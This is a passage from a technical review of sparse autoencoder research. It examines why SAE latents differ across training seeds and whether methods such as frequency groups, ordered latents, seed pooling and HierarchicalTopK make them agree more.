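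If the $1/N$ rule extends to much smaller dictionaries, the break-even point for a dictionary of 16,384 latents is about 61 occurrences per million tokens. The unstable GPT-2 latents of Gerasimov and colleagues fire 1,800 times per million on average, about 30 times as often. The typical unstable latent is therefore unlikely to represent a single concept so rare that the dictionary can barely cover it.

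SAEs trained on images can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for latents that match labelled attributes in a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved with the best-matching latent for that attribute showed them. The paper attributes this to too few training examples, but it is a single case. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised SAEs because standard ones represent rare concepts poorly.

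Peng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect common concepts to reappear. They assume that a model builds each vector from a fixed set of concept directions, and that any two concepts sometimes occur apart. If $p_i$ is the frequency of concept $i$, and $T(m)$ is the summed frequency of all concepts that rank below the $m$ most common, then a good enough SAE of width $m$ recovers every concept with

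$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. "Good enough" means that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible and that $k$ equals the number of concepts in each text. Two seeds that both meet these conditions must agree on the concepts above the bound, so any disagreement would be confined to rarer ones.

However, the guarantee covers few concepts. If frequency falls with rank as $i^{-\alpha}$, the number of guaranteed concepts grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 2$, quadrupling the width doubles that number. The team's simulations recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose. The guarantee may therefore leave out many fairly common concepts that seeds agree on.

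The team also compared SAEs of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, which changes how common each concept is while keeping the language model the same. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match, depending on the pair of collections. At most 15% of principal components, a standard way to describe the main directions in data, had one. Latents that were prevalent in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts. But prevalence here measures how often a latent is strongly active, so this test doesn't separate concept frequency from firing frequency.

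### What unstable latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues looked at what unstable latents respond to in their main GPT-2 setting. They had the language model Qwen3-32B write a short explanation of each latent from examples of text on which the latent fires. They then grouped the latents by the share of other seeds in which they reappear and counted keywords in each group's explanations.

| Keyword | Below 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
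|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

Explanations of unstable latents tend to be about spelling, such as "Tor", "Tro" or "wr" at the start of a word. Explanations of stable latents are more often about phrases or grammar, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The change is steep among the least stable latents, and "phrase" is already about as common as "substring" for those that reappear in 5–10% of seeds. The paper gives no figures for latents that reappear in 10–90% of seeds.

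GPT-5 could often tell which group a latent came from by reading only its explanation. It saw 50 labelled explanations from each group, without being told what the labels meant, and then labelled 100 new ones, split equally between the groups. It got 88 right (95% interval roughly 80% to 93%). Labelling the explanations only by whether they contain the word "substring" would get only about 64% right on such a set.

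In this setting, a real dictionary has about five stable latents for every unstable one, which makes the unstable ones harder to pick out. If GPT-5 were 88% accurate on both groups, only about 58% of the latents it labelled unstable would be unstable.

Similarly, an explanation that mentions a substring is not a reliable sign of instability. The percentages in the table correspond to about 400 unstable latents and 740 stable ones with the word "substring" in their explanations. Within these two groups, 35% of the latents with the word are unstable, compared with 13% of all explained latents. Latents for spelling patterns are more likely to be unstable, but many of them reappear in nearly every seed.

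The explanations are also imperfect evidence of what the latents detect. The counts cover only latents whose explanations scored above 0.7 at predicting where the latent fires, which leaves out about a third of the unstable latents and a quarter of the stable ones. A model that always predicted firing would pass this cut-off with a score of about 0.86, because by the paper's description, 12 of the 14 test passages for each latent are sampled according to its activation. Latents from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also received high-scoring explanations, even though few of those latents reappeared.

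Some unmatched latents respond to things other than spelling. Paulo and Belrose give examples from the MLP of Pythia-160M with accurate explanations, including abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and the word "the" in formal legal language. Only the citations are rare in most text. The closest partners of these latents in the other seed responded to different things, such as punctuation. Paulo and Belrose found these examples by looking for pairs with a good explanation in one seed and a poor one in the other, so they may not be typical. On average, latents found in more seeds had better explanations, but many of those found in only one seed also scored well.

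### Are spelling fragments rare concepts?

A word start such as "Tor" could be a rare concept, or it could equally be an arbitrary piece of a common one, the spelling of word starts. That spelling is relevant on a large share of tokens because every word has a start. The alphabet allows 676 two-letter starts and 17,576 three-letter ones, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents could not hold a separate latent for every three-letter start, although many of these never occur. It has to leave some out or group them, and different seeds may do so differently.

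One unstable GPT-2 latent seems to group word beginnings that have little in common, since its explanation lists words that start with "wa", "por" or "po". Another seed might well group "por" with something else. The two SAEs would then differ in how they divide words among latents, even if both covered the same words.

Rare words may still be involved. GPT-2 represents most common words as single tokens but breaks many uncommon ones into pieces, so a latent for "Tor" may fire mainly on the first piece of uncommon names. Each name could be too rare to have its own latent, while the names together are fairly common. Such a latent stands for a collection of rare things, so calling its concept either rare or common would be misleading.

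The firing frequencies fit this account better than the idea that each unstable latent detects a single rare thing. Unstable latents fire about once every 560 tokens on average, or roughly once per page of text. But many of them could fire much less often than the average, and the explanations don't show whether a latent fires on every word that fits its description. None of the studies of seeds has tested this directly by counting the words that fit each explanation and comparing the counts for stable and unstable latents.

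Two latents can even detect exactly the same thing and still fail to match, if one concept always comes with a broader one. Suppose that a text about John Coltrane always activates the concept of jazz as well. Let $a_1$ be the direction for jazz and $a_2$ the direction for Coltrane, with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

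An SAE can use either side of this equation without changing the reconstruction, the number of latents that fire or the texts on which they fire. But the decoder direction for Coltrane is $a_2$ in one case and $a_2 - \lambda a_1$ in the other. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between these directions is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which is below 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.02. A study that compared only decoder directions would then count the Coltrane latent as missing from the other seed, even if Coltrane was common in the data.

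It isn't clear how often this happens. Comparing when unmatched latents fire would reveal such cases, but Lim and colleagues report this comparison only for stable latents, which already match by direction.

### Where most of the disagreement lies

Even if every rarely firing latent stood for a rare concept, these latents would explain only a minority of the disagreement on Pythia-160M. The table below divides the total shortfall from a cosine of 1 among the frequency bins of Song and colleagues. The last column estimates each bin's share of unrelated pairs, again assuming that close matches average a cosine of 0.91 and unrelated pairs average 0.35.

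| Firings per million tokens | Share of latents | Share of total shortfall | Estimated share of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.8% | 2% | 4% |
| 2.4–54.1 | 15.6% | 24% | 33% |
| 54.1–1,200 | 61.6% | 59% | 57% |
| 1,200–26,700 | 21.8% | 14% | 6% |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0% |

The rarest latents disagree most, with an average shortfall three times that of the middle bin, but there are very few of them. The two rarest bins together account for about a quarter of the total shortfall. They make up a larger share of the unrelated pairs, 37%, because that count ignores the small gaps between close matches. Both shares are probably too high, because the team sorted each pair by the lower of its two frequencies.

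The answer also depends on what counts as rare. If it means firing less often than the dictionary's average, rare latents contribute about 85% of the shortfall. They also make up 78% of the dictionary, so the 85% figure only weakly supports the rare-concept view.

The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that much of the disagreement involves latents of ordinary frequency. On average, a latent in these results reappears in about 75% of other seeds, so 25% of possible matches are missing. The unstable latents, which are 9.8% of the dictionary, account for nearly 40% of the missing matches, and stable latents account for at most about 10%. The remaining 50% to 63% involve latents that reappear in some seeds but not others, and these latents fire about as often as the average latent.

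### A shared region that each seed divides differently

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents come from a low-dimensional region that each seed divides differently. If so, these latents need not be rare. The main dimensions that unstable latents span in one seed also account well for the unstable latents in another, which supports the proposal. To test whether such a region alone can cause disagreement, the team built artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained on this data recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly under every seed, but latents for the directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Rarity could not have caused this difference, because all 100 directions were sampled in the same way and were equally common.

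The artificial case is much more extreme than GPT-2, where the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. It also isn't clear that the SAEs merely divided the plane differently. If the 20 latents from each seed had pointed in random directions within the plane, nearly every latent would have had a match at the 0.7 threshold, so many of the learned latents may have pointed partly out of the plane or not been trained properly. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. Rarity could still contribute on GPT-2, where unstable latents fire less often than stable ones.

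## Does controlling frequency or the order of latents raise agreement?

Training methods that limit firing frequency or put latents in a fixed order can raise agreement for part of the dictionary, but none of them changes frequency alone. Other methods raise agreement while width and average firing frequency stay the same, so these two quantities can't fully explain why seeds disagree.

### Training with frequency groups

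*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), a training method that limits how often each latent fires. In the paper's SAEs, each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. It fires when its encoder score is above zero, so lowering the score's constant offset $b_i$ makes it fire less often.

The team first splits the latents into equal groups and gives each group a target frequency. The main experiments use ten groups, with targets that fall in equal ratios from 10% of tokens to 0.1%. A standard optimizer trains the directions but leaves the offsets alone. Every 50 steps, GBA measures each latent's recent firing frequency $\omega_i$ and adjusts its offset:

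$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - \gamma_-\, r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } \omega_i > p_g \\ \min(b_i + \gamma_+\, \bar r_g,\; 0) & \text{if } \omega_i < 10^{-6} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_g$ is the group's target, $r_i$ is the latent's highest recent score, $\bar r_g$ is the average of $r_i$ over the group's live latents, and the two $\gamma$ terms are small step sizes. A latent that fires too often gets a lower offset, and one that has almost stopped firing gets a higher one. The floor of −1 keeps GBA from silencing a latent whose concept is more common than the highest target.

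The targets act as ceilings, because GBA doesn't adjust a latent that fires less often than its target unless the latent is nearly dead. Many latents probably fire far below their ceilings. The ten targets average about 2.5%, so if every latent fired at its target, roughly 1,600 of the about 66,000 latents in the team's SAEs would fire on each token. But a TopK SAE with $k = 300$ reconstructs about as well, and the two methods perform similarly at equal sparsity, so GBA probably also activates about 300 latents per token, which means the average latent fires on about 0.5% of tokens.

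### The frequency condition for recovering concepts

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every concept in a certain kind of artificial data. Each data point is a sum of a few random concept directions, all concepts are about equally common, and all latents share one target $p$. If each concept occurs in a share $f$ of the data points, and the vectors have $d$ entries, the target must satisfy

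$$f \;\ll\; p \;\ll\; \min\left(f^{(1+h^2)/2},\; d f\right)$$

where $h$ depends on how strongly concepts appear in the data. In plain terms, a latent must fire more often than its concept occurs, but not too much more often. In the team's simulations with three concepts per data point, $h^2$ is 1/3. For a concept that occurs once in 10,000 data points, the target would then have to lie between 0.01% and about 0.2%, provided $d$ is above about 20.

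If two seeds both recover every concept, they must agree on at least one latent for each concept. The theorem doesn't cover the remaining latents, and there could be many of them. With 10,000 concepts, three per data point and a target near the upper limit, the theorem requires about a trillion latents, but the simulations recovered most concepts with about four latents per concept. The theorem also doesn't apply when some concepts are much rarer than others, which is the case the frequency groups are meant to handle.

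The team tested that situation on artificial data with 384 concepts, half of them rarer than the rest. With a single target, recovery dropped sharply once the rarer concepts occurred less than 30% as often as the common ones, but with groups, the SAE still recovered many of them at less than 10%. The experiment varied concept frequency at a fixed width, so it is direct evidence that concept frequency affects what an SAE learns and that frequency targets can partly make up for rarity. However, it measured recovery of known concepts, not agreement between seeds. Making half the concepts weaker instead of rarer also reduced their recovery, and the groups gave no clear advantage in that case.

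### Agreement between seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B

To test agreement, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on the layer 26 MLP output of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with computer code from GitHub as the input text. They compared GBA with TopK and with a standard penalty on activation size, using three seeds for each method. They counted a latent in one run as consistent if it had a close enough counterpart in both other runs, and they varied the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

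GBA latents were more consistent than TopK latents, but in three of the four comparisons they were less consistent than latents from SAEs with the standard penalty, which sets no frequency targets. GBA did better than the standard penalty only among the 0.05% of latents with the highest maximum activation.

These comparisons cover only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33), ranked by maximum activation or by how far their strongest activation stands out from their average. In the smaller set, a single latent changes the result by 3 percentage points. In other studies, latents with high activations also tend to reappear more often, so the results may not carry over to the rest of the dictionary.

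The GBA and TopK SAEs have the same width here, but they differ in how they limit firing, how they learn offsets, and how firing frequency varies across latents. The comparison therefore can't show that the frequency targets caused the gain. GBA with a single group would be a better control. The team trained such SAEs, which reconstructed worse than SAEs with ten groups, but didn't include them in the comparison between seeds.

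### Putting latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train SAEs in which a latent's position matters. After TopK has chosen which latents fire, the loss measures how well the first $\ell$ latents alone reconstruct the activation vector, averaged over different values of $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{F} q_\ell \,\Bigl\lVert h - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i\,a_i \Bigr\rVert^2$$

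The weight $q_\ell$ is the probability of reconstructing from only the first $\ell$ latents. With four latents and equal weights, the first latent contributes to every reconstruction and the last to only a quarter of them. The loss is therefore lower if the most useful latents come first. An ordinary SAE has the same loss in any order. Matryoshka SAEs, the main comparison in the paper, use only a few values of $\ell$, so reordering latents within a block still doesn't change the loss.

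Fixing the order of latents can't raise agreement between seeds by itself, because the usual rules for pairing latents ignore their position. It raises agreement only if it also narrows down which directions the SAE learns.

A small example contradicts Wang and colleagues' theorem that, if the data has a unique sparse dictionary, the minimum of this loss recovers the true directions, sorted by how often they occur. Suppose every data point is one of two equally common unit vectors, 60 degrees apart, and only one latent may fire on each. An SAE that learns both vectors has an average error of 0.5 when it uses only its first latent, and no error when it uses both. If the first latent instead points midway between the vectors and fires on everything, the average error is 0.25 whether the SAE uses one latent or both. This second solution has the lower loss whenever the loss puts more than half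 its weight on the error from the first latent alone.

The order also need not follow frequency. A direction that appears half as often as another but twice as strongly accounts for twice as much of the squared length of the data, so it tends to come first.

The team's main artificial data has 100 directions in 80 dimensions, with frequencies that fall steeply with rank. All directions have the same distribution of strengths, so the most frequent ones are also the most useful. Agreement in the table is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one pairing, over ten seeds.

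| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the true directions | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, fixed blocks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, random blocks | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ordered SAEs agree better with each other and much better with the true directions. If the runs' errors were independent, agreement between runs would be roughly the square of agreement with the true directions. That gives 0.66 for the ordered SAEs, which matches the measured value, but 0.23 for the ordinary ones, where the measured value is 0.57. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to share many of their errors, so a direction that reappears under another seed isn't necessarily a true one.

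The gain may depend on the training set-up, because in these runs the team also froze latents one at a time in order, which it didn't do on language models. In a second artificial setting, adapted from Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs agreed about as well as TopK SAEs. Across methods in that setting, agreement followed reconstruction error more closely when the error counted every direction equally than when common directions dominated it. A poor fit to rare directions affects agreement between two runs but barely changes the usual error.

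### Agreement by position

On language models, ordering raises agreement among the early latents but lowers it among the later ones. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 80$ on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using nine seeds. They measured agreement among the first 128 latents, the first 256, and so on. Ordered SAEs agreed more than Matryoshka SAEs with random blocks until between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and less after that. Over the whole dictionary, they agreed less than Matryoshka SAEs with either random or fixed blocks. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs agreed more than those with random blocks only up to about the first 128 latents, and SAEs with fixed blocks agreed more than both.

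The language-model tests don't include agreement for ordinary TopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs are a weak baseline because they agreed much less than TopK SAEs on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in Song and colleagues' experiments. So it is unclear whether even the early latents of an ordered SAE agree better than the latents of an ordinary one.

The late latents probably agree poorly because training barely changes them. Two ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on different text datasets kept their latents in almost exactly the same order, with an average cosine of about 0.8. Across the full dictionary, latents also changed little from their starting weights. With different seeds, such latents start in different directions and mostly stay there.

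So ordering changes how much training each latent gets, while width and $k$ stay fixed. This supports the idea that too little training can cause disagreement, but it doesn't show that low firing frequency does, because the paper doesn't report how often latents at each position fire. The early latents also have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, much like a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries often agree better anyway. Comparing the first 1,024 latents with a separate SAE of 1,024 latents would help distinguish these explanations.

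### Building a dictionary from several seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues leave the training loss unchanged and choose better starting latents. In their main GPT-2 setting, they add each latent from several SAEs to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a latent already there is at least 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears across the source SAEs. They start the new SAE from the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear and tune it on about 2 million tokens.

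Pooling works partly because each run misses many latents that other runs find. An average SAE in this setting has about 8,550 stable latents and 6,200 in the middle group, which reappear about 62% of the time. Across many runs, there should therefore be at least 6,200 / 0.62 = 10,000 distinct middle-group latents. Adding the stable latents gives about 18,600 candidates for the new dictionary's 16,384 places, so it needs hardly any unstable ones. The share of unstable latents fell quickly with more source SAEs, and a modest number of sources was enough.

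After tuning, the new SAE reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on automatic explanations (0.850 compared with 0.818) and on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 compared with 0.656), but slightly lower on two tests of removing specific information. An SAE built from the latents least likely to reappear did much worse, even compared with one trained just as briefly from random weights.

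The new dictionary has the same width and $k$ as the ordinary one, so its average firing frequency can't be higher. Its agreement is higher partly because the team selected latents that reappeared. The reconstruction result is more informative because it shows that a dictionary of this width can reconstruct well with far fewer unstable latents.

However, the ordinary loss doesn't seem to favour such a dictionary, since tuning for only 0.2% of the usual training made some of the chosen latents less likely to reappear. The paper also doesn't compare two dictionaries built from separate sets of seeds, which would show how reproducible the whole procedure is.

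### Other changes at a fixed width

Two changes to TopK training raise agreement without setting firing frequencies. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and $k = 20$, this raised the average nearest-neighbour cosine between two seeds throughout training. The weight penalty in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also raised agreement, but this result is harder to interpret because the encoder or decoder weights of some latents collapsed to zero during training, which reduced the number of latents in use.

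The clearest figures come from HierarchicalTopK, which Gerasimov and colleagues tested on GPT-2. It trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of $k$, so a token's few strongest latents must give a good reconstruction on their own.

| SAE type | $k$ | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |

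At $k = 64$, the TopK and HierarchicalTopK SAEs both have 16,384 latents and the same average firing frequency, but the share of stable latents is 19 percentage points higher with HierarchicalTopK. Some of the gain could come from training at smaller values of $k$, which also raises agreement in ordinary TopK SAEs. But HierarchicalTopK has more stable latents than even the TopK SAE with $k = 32$, and it explains more of the variance.
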